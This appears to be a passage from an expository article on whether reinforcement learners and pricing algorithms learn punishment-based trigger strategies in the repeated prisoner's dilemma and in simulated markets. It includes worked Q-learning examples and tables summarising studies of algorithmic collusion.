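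Den Boer and colleagues show that a pair can pass this test without being in equilibrium. Suppose Ben keeps the table CDCC and Ann has the table CCDC, so that Ann defects only after it alone has defected. If the researcher forces Ann to defect, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. With the payoffs in their pricing example, Ann loses more than it gained whenever δ is above 0.2653. But Ann never punishes Ben, so Ben could defect in every round while Ann went on cooperating. The researcher would have found this by also testing a forced defection by Ben. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Ann gains overall from its forced defection at every δ below 1, because one round of mutual defection is too mild a punishment.

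Pairs can also produce this pattern by chance. Of the 256 pairs of tables, 64 keep cooperating once both players have cooperated. In ten of these, Ben answers a forced defection by Ann with a defection, and both later return to cooperation. None of the ten is an equilibrium with the usual payoffs for any δ below 1. Either Ben can exploit Ann indefinitely, or Ben resumes cooperating after one round of mutual defection, too soon to deter Ann. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran a similar check on pricing agents in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, and even random tables returned to their old prices in 70% of trials.

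The test can also miss a real threat. Tit-for-two-tats ignores a single defection, so the researcher would have to force two in a row to see a response. In pricing games, the test can also mistake an ordinary response for punishment, because a firm that only maximises its current profit will partly follow a rival's price cut. Tran and Yu therefore count only a response larger than this as punishment.

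### Finding the partner's best plan

A forced defection tests one deviation, but the second claim covers them all. If Ben's table is fixed, Ann faces an ordinary one-player decision problem, and a computer can find the plan that pays best. Let c be the value of the game to Ann when Ben is about to cooperate, and d its value when Ben is about to defect. After a round in which Ben defects, Ben always cooperates next, so Ann should take 1 by defecting in that round instead of 0 by cooperating. This gives

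c = max(3 + 0.8c, 5 + 0.8d) and d = 1 + 0.8c.

The solution is c = 16.11, which Ann reaches by defecting in every round for payoffs of 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. This is 1.11 more than constant cooperation, so the agent fails the second claim, even though a single defection followed by a return to the table gains nothing. It would fail at any δ below 1, because two rounds of defection yield 5 + δ, which is more than the 3 + 3δ from two rounds of cooperation.

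Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same gap in pricing agents: a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best plan raised an agent's profit by 17.5% on average. They conclude that the agents do not deter the deviation that matters, which is right as a statement about equilibrium. But a learner that tries one unusual move at a time mostly deviates briefly, so making brief deviations unprofitable may be enough to keep it cooperating.

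If the agent's strategy is too complex for an exact solution, the researcher can train a new learner against the frozen agent. Finding a profitable plan this way disproves the second claim, but failing to find one doesn't prove the claim, because the learner may have missed a better plan.

### Would the agent do better to let it pass?

For the third claim, suppose Ann has just defected on Ben. If Ben punishes as its table requires, Ben gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 13.89. If Ben ignores the defection and both then follow their tables, they cooperate from that round on and Ben gets 15. Ben gets 1.11 less by punishing, so the agent fails this claim too.

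The next table repeats the calculations for two copies of each strategy at δ = 0.8. The first two columns of numbers compare Ann's payoff with her payoff from constant cooperation, and the last shows what Ben would gain by withholding the punishment once.

| Strategy | Ann defects once | Ann's best plan | Ben lets it pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | +2.00 | +10.00 | no punishment |
| Grim trigger | −6.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
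| Tit-for-tat | −1.11 | 0 | +1.11 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +0.40 | +1.11 | −2.60 |
| Forgiver (the example) | −1.11 | +1.11 | +1.11 |

Grim trigger satisfies all three claims. Tit-for-tat fails only the third, and win-stay, lose-shift only the second.

Trained agents show similar mixtures. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that about a fifth of the simulations in which a deviation was profitable still showed a pattern of punishment and return. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, found that trading agents made the tested deviation unprofitable in all ten trained pairs, and that the punisher earned almost as much as it would have by not reacting. They read this as evidence of collusion. The result supports the first claim, but it supports the second only for the deviation they tested. They also found milder responses that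 would have earned the punisher more, which counts against the third.

### Inferring strategies from ordinary play

Researchers often have only records of matches. The statistical method that Dal Bó and Fréchette used on people works here too, but if Ann and Ben cooperated in every round, it cannot tell apart the eight tables that start with C, however long the record is.

Mistakes make the record more informative. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, the two copies spend about half their time cooperating and half taking turns defecting, so their cooperation rate falls to 75%. Only the moves right after mutual defection distinguish Forgiver from tit-for-tat. About five rounds in a thousand end in mutual defection, so a short record could easily contain none.

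Pal and colleagues object to treating a language model's average response to each outcome as a memory-one strategy if the model saw up to 20 earlier rounds. The model's move after a defection may depend on how often its partner has defected before, and the average would not show this.

### New partners and new incentives

Pairing the agent with agents from other training runs shows whether its cooperation depends on the partner it learned with. Learning has to stay off during the test, because otherwise the new pair may learn to cooperate again. The result also depends on the starting point. If both agents have just cooperated, the example agent keeps cooperating with every strategy in the next table, so the table gives the pair's long-run cooperation rate averaged over the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

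| Partner of the example agent | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 75% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | 62.5% |
| Grim trigger | 44% |

The agent's table is the same in every row, so a fall in cooperation does not show that the agent lost its strategy or never had one. Two grim-trigger players from different runs would score only 25% on this measure, although grim trigger satisfies all three claims. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat a collapse in cooperation between agents from different runs as evidence that cooperation is a convention specific to each pair. That conclusion is sound, but threats of punishment can still sustain such a convention.

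Another test changes the incentives. At δ = 0.4, no threat can support constant cooperation with the usual payoffs. If the example agent, retrained at that value, learned the same table, its cooperation could not be a response to the value of the future. For language models, Pal and colleagues could change the incentives by rewording the question. In one series, mutual cooperation paid 10, mutual defection x, defecting on a cooperator 10 + x, and cooperating with a defector 0. Grim trigger's threshold is then x/10, so raising x by 1 raises the minimum δ for cooperation by 0.1.

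Multiplying all payoffs by ten leaves every equilibrium unchanged, so if an agent behaves differently after this change, Tran and Yu take it as a sign that the agent is following a fixed rule about numbers. They also train agents to value only the current period. If these agents cooperate as much as agents that value future periods, the threat of punishment cannot be the reason for the cooperation.

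An agent can also follow the incentives without having any threat, as the memoryless Q-learners in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* did.

### How much did the designer supply?

No agent starts with nothing, so "unprompted" is a matter of degree. The grades below run from the least help to the most.

| Grade | What the designer supplies | What the agent still has to find |
|---|---|---|
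| 1 | Payoffs, memory of the partner's actions, a long-run objective | That threats can work, which ones, and against whom |
| 2 | All of this and a fixed partner | That threats can work, and which ones |
| 3 | Also hints in the wording, or a partner that already plays a trigger strategy | How to use the hint or answer the partner |
| 4 | A named strategy or an instruction to punish | Only how to carry it out |

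Grades 1 to 3 count as unprompted, although grade 3 barely qualifies. An agent at grade 4 is useful mainly for checking that a test can detect punishment.

Giving an agent memory can make trigger strategies much easier to find. Den Boer and colleagues call collusive equilibria "pre-programmed" because they exist only if the designer has chosen suitable states, actions and exploration. If an agent remembers one round and has two moves, choosing its response to each remembered outcome at random gives it a one-in-eight chance of playing grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift. An agent that receives the whole history has far more strategies to search through.

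Hints in a prompt can be slight. In their trading prompt, Tran and Yu ask the model to maximise total profit and show it the last 30 periods, but never mention competition, collusion or punishment. Pal and colleagues found that adding a sentence such as "Think about winning" moved several models towards constant defection.

### Discovery and recall

Language models also get help at every grade from their training text, which describes tit-for-tat and explains why it works. An agent discovers a trigger strategy if it learns it from its own experience of the payoffs, and recalls one if it recognises the situation and applies a strategy it has read about. Discovery and recall can produce identical response tables.

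Neutral labels make the game harder to recognize, but Pal and colleagues' first experiment kept the famous payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Their questions about the last two rounds are a better test, since researchers have written much less about strategies with longer memory. Another option is to use a game in which tit-for-tat is a mistake. At δ = 0.4 with the usual payoffs, a model that still played tit-for-tat against a copy of itself would probably be recalling it, while one that had worked out the incentives would defect.

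A threat is still real if the agent recalled the strategy from a book, because the partner loses just as much from the retaliation. The three claims therefore apply in the same way. But recall shows only that a model can use human knowledge of the game, and we need evidence of discovery to conclude that the incentives were enough to produce the strategy.

Testing a model before and after further training on the game's payoffs can help to separate learning from recall. But even a response that appears only after training may have begun as recall. Tran and Yu found that training mostly strengthened moves their models already tried often, and that the models almost never tried the costly price war that would have deterred a cheating rival.

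## Do reinforcement learners find trigger strategies in the prisoner's dilemma?

Economists often study this question with Q-learning because its results are easy to inspect. An agent that remembers one round keeps only eight estimates, one for each of its two moves after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Once it stops learning, it always picks the move with the higher estimate, so researchers can read its whole strategy from these estimates.

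### The Q-learning update

Write s for what happened in the last round, with the agent's own move first, so that s is CC, CD, DC or DD. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of its total discounted payoff if it makes move a in situation s and then plays as well as it can. After each round, the agent updates the estimate for the move it has just made:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (payoff + δ × highest Q in the new situation).

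The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly one round changes the estimate. The round leaves the other seven estimates unchanged, including the one for the move the agent didn't make, so the agent also has to explore by choosing at random with some probability ε. Researchers usually lower ε as training goes on.

Suppose Ann and Ben are two Q-learners with the usual payoffs, a discount factor of δ = 0.8 and a learning rate of α = 0.5. In every situation, both start with an estimate of 8 for defecting and 7.5 for cooperating. They have just defected on each other, and neither explores.

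| Round | Last round | Both choose | Estimate that changes | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DD | D | Defect after DD | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.8 × 8) = 7.70 |
| 2 | DD | D | Defect after DD | 0.5 × 7.70 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.8 × 7.70) = 7.43 |
| 3 | DD | C | Cooperate after DD | 0.5 × 7.50 + 0.5 × (3 + 0.8 × 8) = 8.45 |
| 4 | CC | D | Defect after CC | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.8 × 8.45) = 7.88 |
| 5 | DD | C | Cooperate after DD | 0.5 × 8.45 + 0.5 × (3 + 0.8 × 7.88) = 8.88 |

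Permanent mutual defection is worth only 5, so the estimate of 8 for defecting falls until cooperating looks better. Both players switch in round 3 and earn 3 each, which makes cooperating after mutual defection look better still. After mutual cooperation they defect, because they estimate defecting at 8 and cooperating at 7.5. From then on they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. They never try cooperating twice in a row, although cooperating in every round would be worth 15 to each.

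### A partner who is also learning

With enough exploration and a suitably shrinking learning rate, Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best plan in a stationary environment, where the same move in the same situation has the same average consequences. A partner who is also learning breaks this condition. In round 2 of the example, cooperating would have earned Ann 0, because Ben was still defecting. One round later, in the same situation, it earned her 3. Ann's estimates therefore combine results from several of Ben's strategies, including some he no longer uses.

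Theorists can still work out which strategies such learning could settle on. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* simplifies the problem by having the players take turns learning a best reply while the other's strategy stays fixed. If both players use the same strategy, they can stop only if that strategy is a best reply to itself in all four situations.

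Only three of the 16 possible tables pass this test over a range of discount factors. "Always defect" passes at every δ, and grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift pass above their usual equilibrium thresholds. A Q-learner has an estimate for every situation, including those that arise only after a mistake, so these resting points closely resemble subgame-perfect equilibria. Tit-for-tat fails for the same reason it is rarely subgame-perfect. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) extends the analysis to players who remember two rounds.

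Since "always defect" is on the list at every δ, these results leave open whether learners will ever reach one of the cooperative tables.

### Early evidence that memory is not enough

Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites tested Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 1996. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) cite this work to support the point that memory makes cooperative equilibria possible but does not remove the equilibrium in which both players always defect.

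Lerer and Peysakhovich tested policy-gradient learners, which keep a probability for each move in each situation and raise the probability of moves that led to high rewards. The conditions favoured cooperation, with δ at 0.95 and each match starting as if both players had just cooperated. The agents remembered one round, so they could play grim trigger, tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. Even so, they cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better move in a single round, which meant the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

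In evolutionary models, by contrast, tit-for-tat can spread through a population of defectors. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that a few tit-for-tat players lose a little to each defector but gain a lot whenever they meet each other. A learner with a single partner has nobody else to meet, so it only loses if it starts to cooperate conditionally while its partner still defects. They concluded that ordinary self-play would not produce the agents they wanted, and built the rule for punishing and forgiving into the agents themselves.

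### Q-learners and people in the same games

Kasberger and colleagues gave Q-learners the payoffs that Dal Bó and Fréchette had used with people: T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R set at 32, 40 or 48. They combined each R with four discount factors and ran 1,000 pairs in each of the 12 settings. In the main version, the agents remembered one round, the learning rate α was 0.15, and each agent kept the same partner throughout. Training ended when neither agent's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. Kasberger and colleagues then switched learning off and measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds.

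For the human comparison, 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam played the four settings that earlier experiments had not covered. The rest of the human data came from published studies. The table gives the share of cooperative moves. The last column shows results for agents that explored about 50 times as much during training.

| δ | R | People | Q-learners | Q-learners, more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
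| 0.5 | 32 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 45% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 60% | 0.35% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 68% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 32 | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 48 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

With the main settings, people cooperated more than the Q-learners in all 12 games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The Q-learners' highest cooperation rate was 66%, although the paper's main text gives the maximum as 60%.

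The algorithms responded to incentives. They cooperated more as R and δ rose, and never cooperated in the one game where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium (δ = 0.5 and R = 32). But they did not always learn to cooperate when cooperation could be an equilibrium. At δ = 0.75 and R = 40, where cooperation is also risk dominant, they cooperated in only 0.35% of rounds, compared with about 60% for people.

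Kasberger and colleagues point out that people come to the laboratory with a lifetime of experience cooperating and can guess what a partner intends. The algorithms start with no experience and need a very large number of rounds to learn. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show how much people would learn from the incentives alone.

### Which strategies did the Q-learners learn?

The next table shows the strategies in the six games where the Q-learners cooperated most, as percentages of agents in the main version.

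| δ | R | Always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Win-shift, lose-shift | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 48 | 47 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 38 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 43 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 3 | 15 | 8 | 11 | 56 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 34 | 10 | 17 | 9 | 2 | 28 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 23 | 18 | 19 | 13 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 64 | 10 |

The table has no column for grim trigger because its share was zero in every game. Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and their close variants made up 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies when δ was at least 0.9 and R was at least 40.

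The zero partly reflects how Kasberger and colleagues classified the agents. They counted an agent as a grim-trigger player only if its pair had settled into mutual cooperation. If an agent had grim trigger's responses but its pair had not settled into mutual cooperation, they counted it under "always defect", since it would never cooperate again. They note that such agents were fairly common, so some learners did arrive at grim trigger's responses but did not end up cooperating.

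Exploration is a likely explanation. Suppose two grim-trigger players each make a random move in 10% of rounds, so that each plays the wrong move 5% of the time. In any cooperative round, there is almost a 10% chance that somebody defects and starts the punishment. The punishment ends only if both cooperate by accident in the same round, which has a 0.25% chance. They would therefore both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds. A pair playing win-stay, lose-shift usually returns to cooperation within two rounds, so the learners get far more experience of cooperating.

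Kasberger and colleagues also trained agents that remembered two or three rounds. They could no longer classify every table by hand, so they forced agents to deviate in a few random rounds and estimated strategies from the partners' responses. The most common strategies were "always defect" and those in the "tit-for-tat" and "win-shift, lose-shift" families. Grim trigger and its variants never exceeded 0.1%.

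### Win-shift, lose-shift

Kasberger and colleagues were the first to document, in such experiments, a strategy they named win-shift, lose-shift. The agent cooperates if both players defected in the last round and defects otherwise. Two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as Ann and Ben do in the worked example, so they cooperate half the time. Cooperation at R = 48 fell from 66% to 60% when δ rose from 0.9 to 0.95 because more pairs settled into this cycle.

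The strategy does not deter defection. Suppose both players are due to cooperate and Ann defects. Ben defects in the next round, but he would have done so anyway. Ann gains T − R and loses nothing afterwards, so the strategy is never an equilibrium. Ann can repeat this every second round.

Out-of-date estimates keep the agents from noticing that a single defection would be slightly better. At δ = 0.95 and R = 48, a player about to cooperate can expect a total of about 736 from the cycle, while defecting once would be worth 738. But a learner may have last defected alone during a long spell of mutual defection, which is worth 25/(1 − 0.95) = 500. If it still values the aftermath of a lone defection at 500, it estimates the value of defecting at only 50 + 0.95 × 500 = 525, which is 211 less than the value of cooperating.

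At R = 32, the same outdated estimate would make cooperating look only 47 points better, although defecting would actually be 18 points better. This may be one reason the cycle is much rarer there.

The Q-learners cooperated most at δ = 0.9 and R = 48. Even there, only 23% of agents clearly made defection unprofitable for a partner, by playing tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. Two thirds either always cooperated or played win-shift, lose-shift, so a partner could have exploited them.

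### What more exploration changes

More exploration should correct outdated estimates, and it did make the learners' behaviour fit the incentives better. Kasberger and colleagues measured exploration as the average number of times that random moves alone would try each entry in the table, and raised this number from 20 to 1,000. Cooperation increased in the three most favourable games and fell or stayed at zero in the others. With δ = 0.95 and R of 40 or 48, the algorithms cooperated slightly more than people did.

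Longer memory strengthened this effect. Agents that explored this much and remembered two rounds cooperated in at least 96% of rounds in those three games. At δ = 0.75 and R = 48, they cooperated in only 3% of rounds, compared with 27% for agents that remembered one round.

More exploration also changed which strategies the agents learned. In games with δ of at least 0.9 and R of at least 40, win-stay, lose-shift became the most common strategy once exploration was at least five times the original level, and win-shift, lose-shift declined. The agents were moving from a strategy without a threat to one that can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium. When Kasberger and colleagues instead made the agents keep exploring in at least 5% of rounds, win-shift, lose-shift became less common but did not disappear.

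They argue that even extensive exploration does not always lead to an available equilibrium. Their example is the game with δ = 0.95 and R = 32, in which 92% of the agents that explored most always defected, although, according to the paper, win-stay, lose-shift is subgame-perfect there. This is a mistake. Win-stay, lose-shift requires

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) = (50 − 32)/(32 − 25) = 18/7,

or about 2.57, and δ cannot exceed 1. A player who defects gains 18 points and loses at most 7 in the single round of punishment. With R = 40 the minimum is 0.67, and with R = 48 it is 0.09.

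The agents were therefore right not to settle on win-stay, lose-shift at R = 32. Part of the argument still holds, because grim trigger is an equilibrium in this game at any δ above 0.72, and the agents did not find a way to use it to cooperate.

### Fixed partners and strangers

People in the human experiments met a new partner in each match, while the Q-learners in the main version always kept the same one. Kasberger and colleagues therefore trained agents in groups of ten. Each match ended with probability 1 − δ per round, after which the computer shuffled the pairs. The agents also learned a separate opening move.

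Cooperation stayed below 10% unless the discount factor δ was 0.95 and the mutual-cooperation payoff R was at least 40. When agents did cooperate, most of them used grim trigger or one of its variants, and win-shift, lose-shift disappeared. A few agents therefore learned a strategy with a credible threat, even though no partner played a fixed strategy.

A fresh start in each match makes grim trigger more viable, since one mistake no longer ends cooperation for the rest of training. But this can't fully explain the difference, because Kasberger and colleagues also divided play into matches, without changing partners, and the two shift strategies remained the main source of cooperation. It seems to matter more that a fixed pair can change their behavior together. Win-shift, lose-shift emerges when both partners start cooperating after mutual defection at about the same time, which is less likely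 among ten agents with changing partners.

Training also took longer in the larger groups, because all ten agents had to settle. Kasberger and colleagues did not separate the effect of longer training from that of changing partners, so it might account for some of the difference.

### When can theory guarantee cooperation?

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learners can move from "always defect" to win-stay, lose-shift under certain conditions, most importantly that their starting estimates are optimistic.

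In the worked example, Ann and Ben got stuck alternating because their estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation was too low. Suppose that estimate starts at 10 instead of 7.5, the estimate for defecting in the same situation starts at 10.2, and everything else stays the same. They again defect twice and then cooperate. In round 4 they defect after mutual cooperation, and their estimate for this move drops from 10.2 to 9.33. Cooperating now looks better, so they cooperate from round 5 on.

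While the players alternate, defecting after mutual cooperation is worth 9.44 in the long run. If their estimate for cooperating at that point starts below 9.44, they stay in the cycle. If it starts between 9.44 and 15, they eventually leave the cycle and keep cooperating. They also need an estimate above 5 for cooperating after mutual defection, or they would never stop defecting.

With the usual payoffs, this cooperation would not survive much exploration, because a single round of punishment is too mild to deter defection. When Bertrand and colleagues allow exploration, they therefore assume payoffs and a discount factor that make win-stay, lose-shift an equilibrium. If exploration and the learning rate are both low enough, the agents will, with high probability, reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating cycle, so the second part of the result doesn't guarantee that they learn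 a strategy with a threat.

Learners can acquire optimistic values even if the designer doesn't choose them deliberately. With Kasberger and colleagues' payoffs and δ = 0.9, an agent whose partner moves at random does best to defect, earning an average of 37.5 points a round and a discounted total of 375. Permanent mutual defection is worth only 250. A learner that starts among random moves can therefore come to prefer defection while greatly overestimating what it will earn once both players defect. Bertrand and colleagues recommend this kind of random play for setting the starting values. They used it with small neural networks in place of tables, and the networks also moved from "always defect" to win-stay, lose-shift. Kasberger and colleagues' agents started with low estimates, but they also moved almost entirely at random at first, so their estimates may have become too high in the same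 way.

The main weakness of the proof is that both players share one table of estimates. When Ann's estimates change, Ben's change identically, so the players nearly always switch together. Two separate learners can switch at different times, and one then loses by cooperating while the other still defects. Bertrand and colleagues report that Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn (2023) simulated learners with separate tables and still found cooperation most of the time. The agents kept moving between strategies but played win-stay, lose-shift most often.

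Barfuss and Meylahn attribute much of this cooperation to noise in the learning process. A Q-learner updates from single rounds, so a run of unusual rounds can shift its estimates enough to change its strategy. Such changes can lead learners out of mutual defection, but they don't occur in models that replace single rounds with their average.

### Cooperation without memory

The Q-learners in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* cooperated even though they had no memory of past moves and could not punish defection. Each kept only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The paper attributes their cooperation to what it calls spontaneous coupling, in which the two agents' estimates rise and fall together.

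Suppose Ann and Ben have no memory and ignore the future (δ = 0). With α = 0.2, each new estimate is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the latest payoff. Both start with estimates of 2 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting. The table shows their estimates after each round, with the one for cooperating first.

| Round | Ann's move | Ben's move | Ann's estimates | Ben's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
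| 1 | D | D | 2.00, 2.20 | 2.00, 2.20 |
| 2 | D | D | 2.00, 1.96 | 2.00, 1.96 |
| 3 | C | C | 2.20, 1.96 | 2.20, 1.96 |
| 4 | C | C | 2.36, 1.96 | 2.36, 1.96 |
| 5 | D (exploring) | C | 2.36, 2.57 | 1.89, 1.96 |
| 6 | D | D | 2.36, 2.25 | 1.89, 1.77 |
| 7 | C | C | 2.49, 2.25 | 2.11, 1.77 |

Mutual defection yields so little that both players soon try cooperating, and mutual cooperation then raises their estimates of its value. In round 5, Ann happens to defect. Ben gets nothing for cooperating and switches to defection. After one round of mutual defection, both cooperate again.

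Ben does not remember Ann's defection, and neither player gives any weight to the future, yet their moves look exactly like win-stay, lose-shift with one round of punishment. A forced-deviation test would therefore be misleading if the agents kept learning during it. If learning were switched off after round 4, Ben would cooperate whatever Ann did.

This cooperation is not permanent. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* finds it at moderate exploration rates, where phases of cooperation alternate with phases of defection, as *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes. Bertrand and colleagues explain that, in a simplified model that averages out the randomness, the learners can never settle on a higher estimated value for cooperating than for defecting. The model has a resting point where the learners always defect and, for some payoffs and exploration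 rates, another where the two estimates are equal. Kasberger and colleagues also cite Arthur Dolgopolov's *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (2024) as evidence that Q-learners can cooperate without memory.

Coupling depends on each agent updating its estimate only for the move it made. If Ann also worked out after each round what the other move would have earned, its estimate for defecting would soon be higher than its estimate for cooperating, because defecting always earns 1 or 2 points more against the same move by Ben. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* proves that agents designed to make such comparisons learn to defect instead of coupling.

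The same process can operate in agents with memory. Win-shift, lose-shift emerges when mutual defection lowers two agents' estimates together until both try cooperating. Kasberger and colleagues report that Marta Boczoń and colleagues (2024) trained Q-learners with two internal states in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found more cooperation when the agents updated only the move they had made. If threats alone sustained the cooperation, better information about the move not made should not have reduced it.

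## Do pricing algorithms sustain high prices by threats?

Firms that compete on price face a prisoner's dilemma with many moves instead of two. Two rivals earn more if both charge a high price, but either could win customers from the other by charging a little less. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high without an agreement. Competition authorities mostly pursue explicit agreements, so pricing software that learned to collude by trial and error might escape enforcement.

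Economists call high prices collusive only when a scheme of rewards and punishments makes undercutting unprofitable. Simulated pricing agents often learn to charge high prices, but economists disagree about whether the threat of punishment keeps those prices high.

### Two Q-learners in a simulated market

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated two firms with similar products that each cost 1 to make. If each firm maximises its profit in the current round, both charge 1.473, which is the equilibrium of the stage game. To maximise their joint profit, both would charge 1.925. Den Boer and colleagues worked out what a firm earns per round if it can charge only these two prices:

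| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.925 | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| Firm charges 1.473 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

Cheating pays much less here than in the standard prisoner's dilemma. A firm that undercuts gains 0.030, then loses 0.115 in one round of competitive prices. Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore an equilibrium once δ reaches about 0.27. If firms can choose from more prices, the most profitable response to a rival charging 1.925 is to charge about 1.66. This earns 0.41 and raises the minimum δ for a one-round punishment to about 0.65. Calvano and colleagues set δ at 0.95, so even a short price war could deter cheating.

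The agents in Calvano and colleagues' study chose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97 and remembered both firms' prices from the last round. Each agent therefore had 225 possible situations and 3,375 values to estimate. The agents began by pricing at random and explored less as training went on. A session ended when neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, which took from about 400,000 to several million rounds. The study covered 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 sessions for each.

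The profit gain is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across all the combinations. In the combination studied most closely, it was 85%, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.320 per round. Prices were constant in 64% of those sessions, though the two firms often charged different amounts. In the rest, prices moved in cycles, mostly of two rounds.

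The gain shrank but did not vanish when Calvano and colleagues made collusion harder:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, one with costs of 0.25 instead of 1 | 71% |
| Two firms, large random changes in demand | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

In the last case, the punishments were mild and cheating was often profitable, so some of those high prices had no effective threat behind them.

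Timo Klein (2021) had Q-learners take turns setting prices, and their prices also settled above the competitive level. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, describes the punishments in Klein's study as harsh enough to make cheating unprofitable. Calvano's group later studied agents that could observe their rivals only imperfectly, the central problem in Green and Porter's cartel theory. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) reports that imperfect observation weakened collusion modestly but did not eliminate it.

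### The evidence for a threat

If threats keep prices high, prices should fall when threats cannot work. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor δ, the profit gain dropped from over 80% to 16% at δ = 0.35. Part of that 16% may come from the limited set of available prices, because the nearest available price above the competitive level already yields a gain of about 12%. Agents with no memory, which cannot punish, also priced nearly competitively.

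However, the profit gain rose slightly again as δ fell from 0.35 towards zero, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning. They also cite a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which Q-learners chose quantities instead of prices and restricted output even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory. The absence of a threat therefore doesn't guarantee competition.

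The most influential evidence comes from a test in which Calvano and colleagues forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single round. In sessions where both agents had settled on 1.78, the rival then lowered its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the deviating agent's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

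After a small cut, from 1.78 to 1.74, the cheater lowered its price by a further 11% in the next round. Calvano and colleagues argue that a price war would produce this pattern, whereas a system drifting back to its resting point would not first move further away. The argument is weaker for an agent that looks up its price in a table, because neighbouring entries can contain very different prices, so the agent need not return smoothly.

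Calvano and colleagues also compared each agent's choices with its best reply to the other's final strategy. At the prices the agents actually charged, both chose best replies in about half of the sessions, and the average loss from imperfect choices was only 0.2%. The agents usually responded to a price cut, and the response usually made the cut unprofitable. But very few pairs were in subgame-perfect equilibrium, so carrying out the response was rarely optimal in every situation.

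### Genuine and spurious collusion

In a later article, Calvano's group distinguished genuine collusion, where a threat makes cheating unprofitable, from spurious collusion, where cheating would be profitable but the agents haven't learned this. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the group classed high prices that come from optimistic starting estimates as spurious, and the 2020 results as genuine because the agents responded to price cuts and colluded less when they valued the future less.

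The 2020 experiment shows why the distinction is needed. When Calvano and colleagues gave the agents very high starting estimates of what each price would earn and switched off random exploration, the agents colluded almost perfectly. At first, each price an agent tried earned less than estimated, so the agent tried others, and this was enough for the pair to find high prices.

Several critics trace high prices to incomplete learning. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied agents that maximize only current profit. When these agents also calculated after each round what the prices they had not chosen would have earned, their prices fell to the competitive level. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin similarly suspected that the agents had explored too little to discover that undercutting is profitable. Both mechanisms resemble the spontaneous coupling of memoryless Q-learners in the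 prisoner's dilemma. High prices can therefore arise without threats, but studying agents that ignore future profit cannot establish whether farsighted agents have learned to punish.

Den Boer and colleagues examined farsighted agents directly. They trained 1,000 pairs with only the two prices in the first table, so that they could identify every strategy. At δ = 0.95, the pairs ended up as follows:

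| Final strategies | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both play win-stay, lose-shift | 41% |
| Both play grim trigger | 2.4% |
| Both always charge the competitive price | 3.6% |
| Some other combination, not an equilibrium | 53% |

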